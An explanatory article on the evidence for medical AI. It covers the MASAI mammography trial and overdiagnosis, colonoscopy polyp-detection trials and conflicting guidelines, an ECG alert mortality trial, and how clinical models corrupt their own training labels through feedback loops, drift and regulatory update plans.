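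The benefit may have grown during the trial. An analysis of the first 80,000 women found an increase of about 20%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the benefit grew because the radiologists learned to use the software better. The early difference was not statistically significant, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, so chance could also explain the change.

### Interval cancers and the 12% reduction

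The *Lancet* published the main result in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

Many reports presented the ratio as a 12% reduction. *MASAI RCT* (2026), by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put the figure in its headline. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* treated the reduction as established. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, called the decreases significant.

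The trial did not establish that the AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear in about 41% of trials like this one.

MASAI did show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. This result is valuable for a hospital that is short of radiologists, because the software could save 44% of the readings without a large rise in missed cancers, but it is much weaker support for adopting the software to improve women's health.

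If the true rates were the ones in MASAI, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12% reduction with statistical significance.

Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Gommers and colleagues' figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so every extra detection raises sensitivity, even if the cancer is harmless. If the AI group had found its 338 cancers but still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers.

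### The extra diagnoses

For every 1,000 women screened, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers at screening, and 0.21 fewer women had an interval cancer. After two years, about 1.2 more women per 1,000 had therefore been diagnosed with cancer, or 65 more across the whole AI group.

Without AI, radiologists might have found some of these 65 cancers one screening round later. They might have found others only after several rounds, and some never, which would make those overdiagnosed. A few may be due to chance in how the women were divided into groups. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the cancers would have caused symptoms by then.

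The next round of screening would help show when, if ever, the 65 extra cancers would have surfaced without the AI. Suppose radiologists read both groups' mammograms in the same way and find 260 cancers in the control group. If the AI had found all 65 exactly one round early, they should find about 195 in the AI group. If they find 260 in both groups, the 65 would have surfaced after that round or never.

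This comparison works only if both groups' later scans are read the same way. If one group continues with AI, another round of cancers will be found early, which will hide the later fall in cancers found. The comparison also measures only the overdiagnosis that AI adds to ordinary screening. If AI finds a harmless lesion in one woman and a radiologist finds a similar one in a woman in the control group two years later, the totals will match, even though both women will have had unnecessary treatment.

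### Which cancers the software found

Cancer type gives some clues. Luminal A tumours are a slower-growing kind of invasive breast cancer with a better outlook, while the other invasive subtypes are more likely to appear between screens, as interval cancers. The table counts both the cancers found at screening and the interval cancers. The counts can be compared directly because the groups were almost the same size.

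| | At screening: AI, control | Interval: AI, control | Total: AI, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, not luminal A | 98, 77 | 43, 59 | 141, 136 |
| Other invasive, mostly luminal A | 172, 140 | 32, 30 | 204, 170 |
| In situ | 68, 45 | 7, 4 | 75, 49 |
| All | 338, 262 | 82, 93 | 420, 355 |

The trial's most encouraging result was for the more dangerous subtypes. Radiologists in the AI group found 21 more of these cancers at screening, and 16 fewer of them appeared as interval cancers. The total number of these cancers was nearly equal in the two groups, as expected if the AI helped radiologists find cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years.

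In the other two rows, by contrast, radiologists found 32 more of the slower invasive cancers and 23 more in situ cancers, with no matching fall in interval cancers of either type. These two rows account for 55 of the 65 extra diagnoses.

That doesn't prove they are overdiagnosed, because a slow cancer may take longer than two years to cause symptoms. The counts are also small. The difference of 16 between 43 and 59 interval cancers is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and Gommers and colleagues present the breakdown by type as descriptive.

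The total number of cancers over 20 mm gives a similar impression. The AI group had 82, including 44 found at screening, and the control group had 96, including 48 found at screening. Fewer large cancers would be a good sign, but a difference of 14 could easily be due to chance.

Hernström and colleagues interpret the extra detections as mostly useful. The additional invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests doctors caught them early. Of the 21 additional cases of DCIS, 12 were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and none were low-grade. The researchers acknowledge that the other nine, which were intermediate-grade, could add to overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, goes further and takes the small, node-negative tumours as a sign of "genuine clinical benefit rather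 than overdiagnosis".

The panel's inference is weak because a small tumour with clear lymph nodes could be a dangerous cancer found early or one that was never going to spread. The lack of extra low-grade DCIS is better evidence, since it rules out one likely source of overdiagnosis. But low-grade tumours (100 against 67) accounted for 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers, and these are also among the less threatening kinds. This part of the results is compatible with Adamson and Welch's warning that software trained on pathologists' diagnoses will find more cancers without necessarily finding more of the ones that matter.

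From these figures, the software appears to have found some dangerous cancers early and a larger number of slower-growing ones whose importance is unknown. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, was more positive in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain and accepted the 12% reduction. He also noted that the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country, and did not measure long-term outcomes.

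### Other mammography studies and EDITH

Several studies outside MASAI have found higher detection with AI. Wang and colleagues describe PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, at a similar recall rate. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

Neither study was randomised, so differences in the women or the radiologists between the AI and comparison groups could have affected the number of cancers found. Still, the German and Danish increases (18% and 17%) fall within MASAI's interval of 9% to 51%, so higher detection is unlikely to be peculiar to one Swedish region.

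Some studies use a paired design, in which each mammogram is read both with and without AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD in Sweden, where the software acted as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Mammograms that the software scored high enough went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

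A paired study needs fewer women to compare detection, because the same women provide both results. But it can't compare interval cancers. If only the AI flags a woman's cancer, doctors treat it, and nobody learns whether it would have caused symptoms before her next screen. Hernström and colleagues cite two paired studies in which adding AI raised detection by only 4% to 5%, perhaps because those studies used different software or gave radiologists less access to its results.

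Retrospective studies can test more ambitious ways of saving time, but with less certainty. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses an analysis of 30,724 old scans from Norway. If radiologists had given only the high-risk scans a second reading, the human reading volume could have fallen by about 70%, with 2.7% of screen-detected cancers missed. The analysis can't show how radiologists would behave if they knew a scan had a low score.

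Britain is now running a much larger trial, EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health). The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported on 4 December that recruitment had begun and that the National Health Service (NHS) would invite nearly 700,000 women.

Even EDITH might not show whether AI-supported reading reduces interval cancers. If all 700,000 women took part, half of them had AI-supported reading, and the rates were the same as in MASAI, there would be about 540 interval cancers in the AI group and 620 in the other. The trial would then have only a slightly better than even chance of reaching statistical significance. But British women are screened every three years, so more cancers will appear between screens than in Sweden, which would improve the odds.

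### Finding polyps during colonoscopy

Many more randomised trials have tested detection software in colonoscopy than in mammography, but detection is further from the clinical goal in the colonoscopy trials. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes growths called polyps. One common type, the adenoma, can turn into cancer over several years, so colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as detect it early. The software highlights possible polyps on the video in real time.

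The usual endpoint in colonoscopy trials is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, a position statement of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients.

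| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 44.7% | 36.7% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Patients with non-neoplastic polyps | 34.0% | 28.8% |

Advanced adenomas are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. For every 100 colonoscopies, the software helped doctors find about 22 more adenomas, only one of them advanced. The increase in advanced adenomas is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from one fewer to two more. Doctors also found more non-neoplastic polyps, which they may remove even though these polyps are not precancerous.

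Another measure in the same review is more favourable. Doctors found at least one advanced growth in 12.7% of patients when using AI and 11.5% without it, an increase that just reached statistical significance. This measure also includes advanced serrated lesions, a flatter type of polyp that can become cancer. The software may help doctors find a few more important polyps, but most of the extra polyps it finds are small.

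### From polyps to cancers

None of the trials measured whether patients later developed or died of colorectal cancer. Researchers instead used a computer model to simulate ten years of follow-up for 100,000 people in their sixties, assuming everyone attended every appointment. The table gives the results per 10,000 people.

| Over ten years | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
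| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People who need follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

The death figures come from the statement's table. Its main text swaps them by mistake, although it still describes the difference as two fewer deaths.

If the central estimates are right, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer avoided. The increase in follow-up is more certain than the number of cancers avoided. Guidelines base the follow-up schedule on what the doctor found, so finding more adenomas leads almost automatically to more follow-up. The estimate of cancers avoided depends on how adenoma detection relates to later cancer.

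The model takes the relationship between adenoma detection and cancer risk from an observational study, in which patients whose doctors had higher adenoma detection rates were less likely to develop colorectal cancer afterwards. It assumes that raising a doctor's rate with AI would lower patients' risk as much as having a doctor whose rate was already that high.

Clinical experts who advised the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for the NHS, doubted this. According to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), they argued that doctors who had high detection rates before AI probably had better technique and saw more of the bowel wall. The software, by contrast, can mark only what is already on the screen.

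Suppose one doctor examines 95% of the bowel wall and finds an adenoma in 45% of patients, while another examines 80% and finds one in 37%. With AI, the second doctor notices more tiny polyps and also reaches 45%, but still misses any large polyp in the 20% of the bowel wall that the camera never shows. Using the cancer rate among the first doctor's patients to predict the rate among the second's would therefore overestimate the benefit of AI.

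As with medical costs and illness, the proxy worked in the setting where researchers studied it, but it may not work once a tool changes it in a different way. A clinical expert told the NICE committee that fewer than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer, so finding many more of them could have little effect.

A trial could test this directly by following patients until some develop cancer. If AI reduces cancers diagnosed after colonoscopy from 34 to 23 per 10,000 over ten years, as the model predicts, a trial would need about 37,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Each group would be larger than all 44 existing trials combined. Detecting a reduction of two deaths per 10,000 would require about 550,000 people in each group.

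### Three panels, three recommendations

Three expert panels considered largely the same evidence and reached different conclusions.

*Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), a *BMJ* guideline, made a weak recommendation against routine use of the software. The panel considered the effect on cancer highly uncertain and the effect on deaths small or absent, while many patients would probably need more colonoscopies. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation because the software helps find polyps but its effect on preventing cancer remains unclear. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour, by 13 votes to 6.

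The European result is especially revealing because ESGE used the *BMJ* panel's evidence tables. Its members voted on two prepared statements that described nearly the same uncertain benefits and likely burdens. One statement gave more weight to avoiding anxiety, overdiagnosis and extra colonoscopies, and the other to the chance of avoiding cancer. Members were therefore voting mostly on which of these concerns would matter more to patients.

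Neither panel had good evidence on what a well-informed patient would choose, so both had to guess. The *BMJ* group found that patients value a lower risk of death but worry about overdiagnosis and frequent follow-up. It found no studies of what patients think about this software.

Other differences between the panels could have influenced their recommendations. The *BMJ* panel included three patients and seven specialists in research methods, while ESGE chose its panel from its own members with expertise in colonoscopy and let only those without financial ties to the products vote. ESGE's recommendation covers screening and the follow-up of earlier polyps, whereas the *BMJ* recommendation also covers people who have a colonoscopy because of symptoms.

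Calculating net benefit wouldn't settle the matter, because reasonable people could disagree about whether avoiding one cancer is worth follow-up for 58 more people. That estimate also assumes that the link between adenoma detection and cancer still holds with AI. If the experts who advised NICE are right, each cancer avoided requires follow-up for more than 58 extra people, and ESGE's position becomes harder to defend. All three panels could change their minds if a trial showed fewer cancers with AI, and the AGA plans to update its guideline within one to two years.

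In March 2026, NICE allowed the NHS to use six products for four years on condition that the companies collect more evidence, and restricted four others to research. Its reviewers examined 70 studies and found that no single product significantly improved the detection of advanced adenomas. The pooled result from the 44 trials may have reached significance only because it drew on many more patients.

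The companies must report detection by the size and type of polyp, along with changes in patients' care and rates of cancer after colonoscopy. NICE will then decide whether the products should be used routinely. It estimated about a 50% chance that each product is good value for money, and noted that its economic model left out some of the cost of extra follow-up.

This seems a sensible response to the uncertainty, provided the companies collect the data on cancer. Four years may be too short to measure cancer outcomes, but at least one study of the software was already recording them. The NHS will know little more than it does now if it bases its next decision on adenoma detection alone.

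### A trial that counted deaths

Trials can measure some models' effect on deaths because the patients are already ill. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested a model in Taiwan that had learned to use an ECG to predict a patient's risk of death. The randomised trial included 15,965 hospital patients. In one group but not the other, doctors received a warning when the model rated a patient as high-risk.

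Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group had died, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of death in the two groups, was 0.83 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.99). The reduction was concentrated in patients with high-risk ECGs, whose hazard ratio was 0.69. These patients received more intensive care when their doctors had the warning.

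In this trial, the label, the endpoint and the clinical goal were nearly the same, so nobody had to assume that detecting more of something would save lives. The trial was possible because about 4% of the patients died within three months. At the British death rate used earlier, about 0.02% of women in a breast screening trial would die of breast cancer within three months.

Deaths are still an imperfect training label. Like the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, this model may give low scores to patients who survive only because of the care they usually get. But the trial measured the effect of the alerts, including any harm from these errors.

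The result still needs confirmation from other hospitals, because the upper end of the confidence interval is close to 1. The warning also indicates only that a patient is in danger, not which disease is responsible, so doctors have to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. Hospitals with fewer intensive care beds or less experienced staff may not get the same benefit.

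## Retraining and monitoring after deployment

The alerts in the Taiwanese ECG trial seem to have prevented deaths. This complicates retraining, because some patients with dangerous ECGs now appear in the records as survivors. Once staff act on a model's scores, the scores affect the labels used to train the next version. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop.

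### Three ways a model changes its own labels

Alerts can prevent the events a model predicts. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 ward patients as likely to deteriorate. Without alerts, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, along with 20 of the other 900. Staff treat all the flagged patients, which prevents 30 of the 40 cases.

| | Without alerts | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
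| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| PPV | 40% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 33% |
| AUROC of the alert | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Thirty correct warnings now appear in the records as false alarms. If treatment prompted by the model's warnings had prevented 38 of the 40 cases, the AUROC would be 0.50, which is no better than chance.

A model retrained on these records would give patients like the flagged 100 a risk of 10%. If the hospital alerts at 20%, the alerts for these patients would stop, and 40 in every 100 would again deteriorate. The next retraining would then bring the alerts back. Repeated retraining can also settle on a misleading score between the treated and untreated risks. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated. If doctors treat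 in proportion to the score, the score could settle at 30%, leading them to treat the patient too mildly.

A low predicted chance of survival can lead a hospital to withhold treatment, and retraining on the resulting deaths can lower the prediction further. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that helps decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only above 10%, so patients like this one go without it and die. The retrained model then puts their chance of survival at 0%. Even if better machines could by then save 25 in 100 of these patients, the hospital's records would not show it, because none of them receive ECMO.

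When a model's alerts prompt tests, the resulting records can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 2,000 people at random, and 50 people in each group have a disease. Doctors test 80% of the flagged people and 20% of the others, and untested people are recorded as healthy. The records then show 40 cases among the flagged people and 10 among the others, which gives the random flags an AUROC of 0.65. If the flags had instead followed something like postcode, a model retrained on these records would learn to associate the flagged postcodes with four times the risk.

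A model that detects pneumonia on X-rays is exposed mainly to this testing effect, because later treatment can't change what was in the lungs when the technician took the image. Models that predict future events are exposed to all three. For example, a sepsis alert can prompt a blood culture, which makes a sepsis label more likely, and antibiotics, which may prevent the organ failure that the label requires.

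### Accurate predictions that harm patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when a model can harm patients without losing its ability to rank them by risk. In the main example, a cancer centre wants to reduce its use of palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

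In a hypothetical example, the centre initially gives everyone radiotherapy, and 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without radiotherapy, survival is the same for slow-growing tumours, but only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. When the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival differs more between the two groups.

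The formal result covers a model with one yes-or-no input, in a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. If the hospital now treats only patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms nobody, the AUROC can't fall. The new policy is harmful if it withdraws treatment from patients who would have benefited. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy before deployment, so a good validation study doesn't rule out a harmful policy. In the researchers' numerical experiments, harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

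### Reading a change in AUROC

The same analysis shows that a rising or falling AUROC is ambiguous, because in this simple setting its meaning depends on what the hospital did before.

| Patients treated under the model | Treatment before the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
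| Those at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The ward alerts belong in the bottom row of the table, where a fall in AUROC means that treatment is preventing events. Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, and their patients change over time, so van Amsterdam and colleagues don't recommend using the table to judge new models. In practice, a fall can also mean that the model has stopped working. A stable AUROC might mean that nobody acts on the alerts, or that extra tests raise it about as much as prevented events lower it.

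Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment made no difference. In the ward example, the model is miscalibrated because successful care reduced the risk from the predicted 40% to the 10% shown in the records.

### Simulations of retraining

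*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what happens when hospitals act on predictions and then reuse the data. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. They compared models at a fixed sensitivity of 90%.

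- A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining.
- A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% when the hospital already had a kidney injury model in use. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, which changes the relationship the new model has to learn.
- When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

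Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case. The performance losses they found after retraining depend on assumptions about how often clinicians act on a model's predictions and how well the resulting interventions work, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The results therefore show that retraining can make a model worse, but not how often it does.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) shows that results can get worse even as the fitting procedure improves. In the ward example, a perfectly fitted new model would learn the misleading 10% exactly, while a cruder one might overestimate it and keep some of the alerts.

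The problem also arises outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the fourth version of SPARRA, which Scotland uses to predict emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners could already see scores from the third version and may have acted on them.

### What to record

None of these effects can be separated afterwards unless the hospital keeps four things for every patient, including those without an alert:

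1. **The score**, with the time, the inputs and the version of the model.
2. **The alert**, including whether the system displayed it and whether anyone opened it.
3. **The action**, such as a test, a drug or a transfer, and when it happened.
4. **The outcome**, and whether a test established it or the record merely lacks a diagnosis.

Many hospitals will find the action staff take after an alert the hardest item to record, because a nurse who checks a patient more often may leave no record of it. It is also the most informative item. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that if staff usually follow a model's advice and its accuracy seems to be falling, the model may be working.

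### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it measures | Ethical cost | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods without alerts | Outcomes under usual care | Everyone in that period goes without alerts | Seasons and other changes distort the comparison |
| Random patients without alerts | Outcomes under usual care | Some patients lose any benefit of the alerts | Staff may apply what the alerts taught them to these patients too |
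| Causal adjustment for treatment | Estimated outcomes without alerts | A wrong estimate could keep a faulty model in use | It needs detailed records and an assumption nobody can test |
| Random audit tests of low-score patients | Disease that the model and doctors missed | People who are probably healthy undergo tests | Each case found takes many tests |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding a model's risk scores from doctors for a random group of patients, then training the next model on that group alone. Patients who had a score but no treatment are not a substitute because doctors chose not to treat them, so they are not a random sample. The group can be a small share of patients. For a model that helps decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure, they estimated that the best size was 10,271 out of 400,000 pregnancies,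 or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313. Both figures are illustrative because they are based on synthetic patient data.

Proponents of holding patients out argue that it may be unethical not to do so, because a biased update exposes everyone to bad predictions, while a held-out group limits the harm to a few. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, object that withholding alerts may put patients at risk once the alerts are part of standard care. This objection is stronger the more the alerts help patients. If the Taiwanese alerts really prevent seven deaths per 1,000 patients, withholding them from 2,000 patients would lead to about 14 more deaths. The objection is much weaker for an alert with no proven benefit.

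Withholding alerts for some patients stops the model from influencing their care, but their outcomes still depend on how doctors treat them. A pneumonia model trained on these patients would still rate asthmatics as low-risk if doctors kept sending them to intensive care.

**Causal adjustment.** The hospital can instead keep all its alerts and estimate how many events they prevented. In the ward example, 10 of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated. If treatment prevents 75% of cases, 40 would have deteriorated without it, which gives the true PPV of 40%. If the hospital wrongly assumed that treatment prevents only 50%, it would estimate the PPV at 20%.

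Ansari and colleagues tested a more general version in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% and the observed PPV by about 65%, while the corrected values stayed close to the true ones. The method requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, with no unrecorded reasons for treating some patients and not others. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it wouldn't suit a sepsis model that updates its score every 20 minutes. Simply adding treatment to the model's inputs can make the problem worse, because sicker patients get more treatment and the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

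**Audit testing.** Neither of these methods finds disease in untested people. To find it, a hospital has to test a random sample of patients with low scores. If it tests 300 out of 9,000 and finds three cases, the estimated rate of missed disease in this group is 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. The team can also use the results to retrain the model, giving each one a weight of 30 because each tested patient represents 30 patients with low scores. As with the random testing suggested earlier for selective labels, the test has to be cheap and safe. In cancer screening, an audit would also cause some overdiagnosis.

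*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop between predictions and training data, but also leave the model with little information about the patients it flags.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients, which tests whether the model still helps rather than whether it still predicts well. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

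### Ordinary drift

A model can also become less accurate when nobody acts on its predictions, because the patients, inputs or labels change over time. This change is called drift. A hospital may buy a scanner that produces sharper images, or a new billing rule may change which pneumonias receive a code. Changing the definition of a disease can have a larger effect, as when the switch between sepsis definitions multiplied the number of cases by two and a half. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts because their pattern had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

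Retraining helps with this kind of change. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. The average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months did not improve it further (0.892). In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 without any. Both studies replayed past records, so the predictions could not affect the outcomes.

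A hospital with a live model faces both drift and feedback, and retraining on all recent patients may correct for drift while making feedback worse. Some checks avoid this problem because they don't require outcomes. If the share of X-rays that a model flags jumps from 5% to 9% in the week a new scanner arrives, the scanner is the likely cause. Monitoring outcomes is slower. In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) note that the AUROC is easy to interpret but slow to reveal a problem. They add that checking for overconfident predictions in every subgroup is faster but can raise an alarm over a very small group.

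### Changes agreed with regulators in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) lists the plan's three parts: the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Changes outside the plan may still need one. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

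In May 2026, Eglovitch reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that most manufacturers of AI devices don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). As of 2023, when Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues revised their paper, the EU required new approval for each model update.

A plan for updating a model depends on the evidence used to trigger and test each update. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's guiding principles for focusing on predictive performance. In the ward example, a plan to retrain the model whenever its PPV fell would produce a new model that stopped the alerts, and this model would pass a test on the same records. The manufacturer could avoid this by specifying in the plan which patients will supply the new labels, how it will account for treatment, and which patient outcomes must not get worse after the update.
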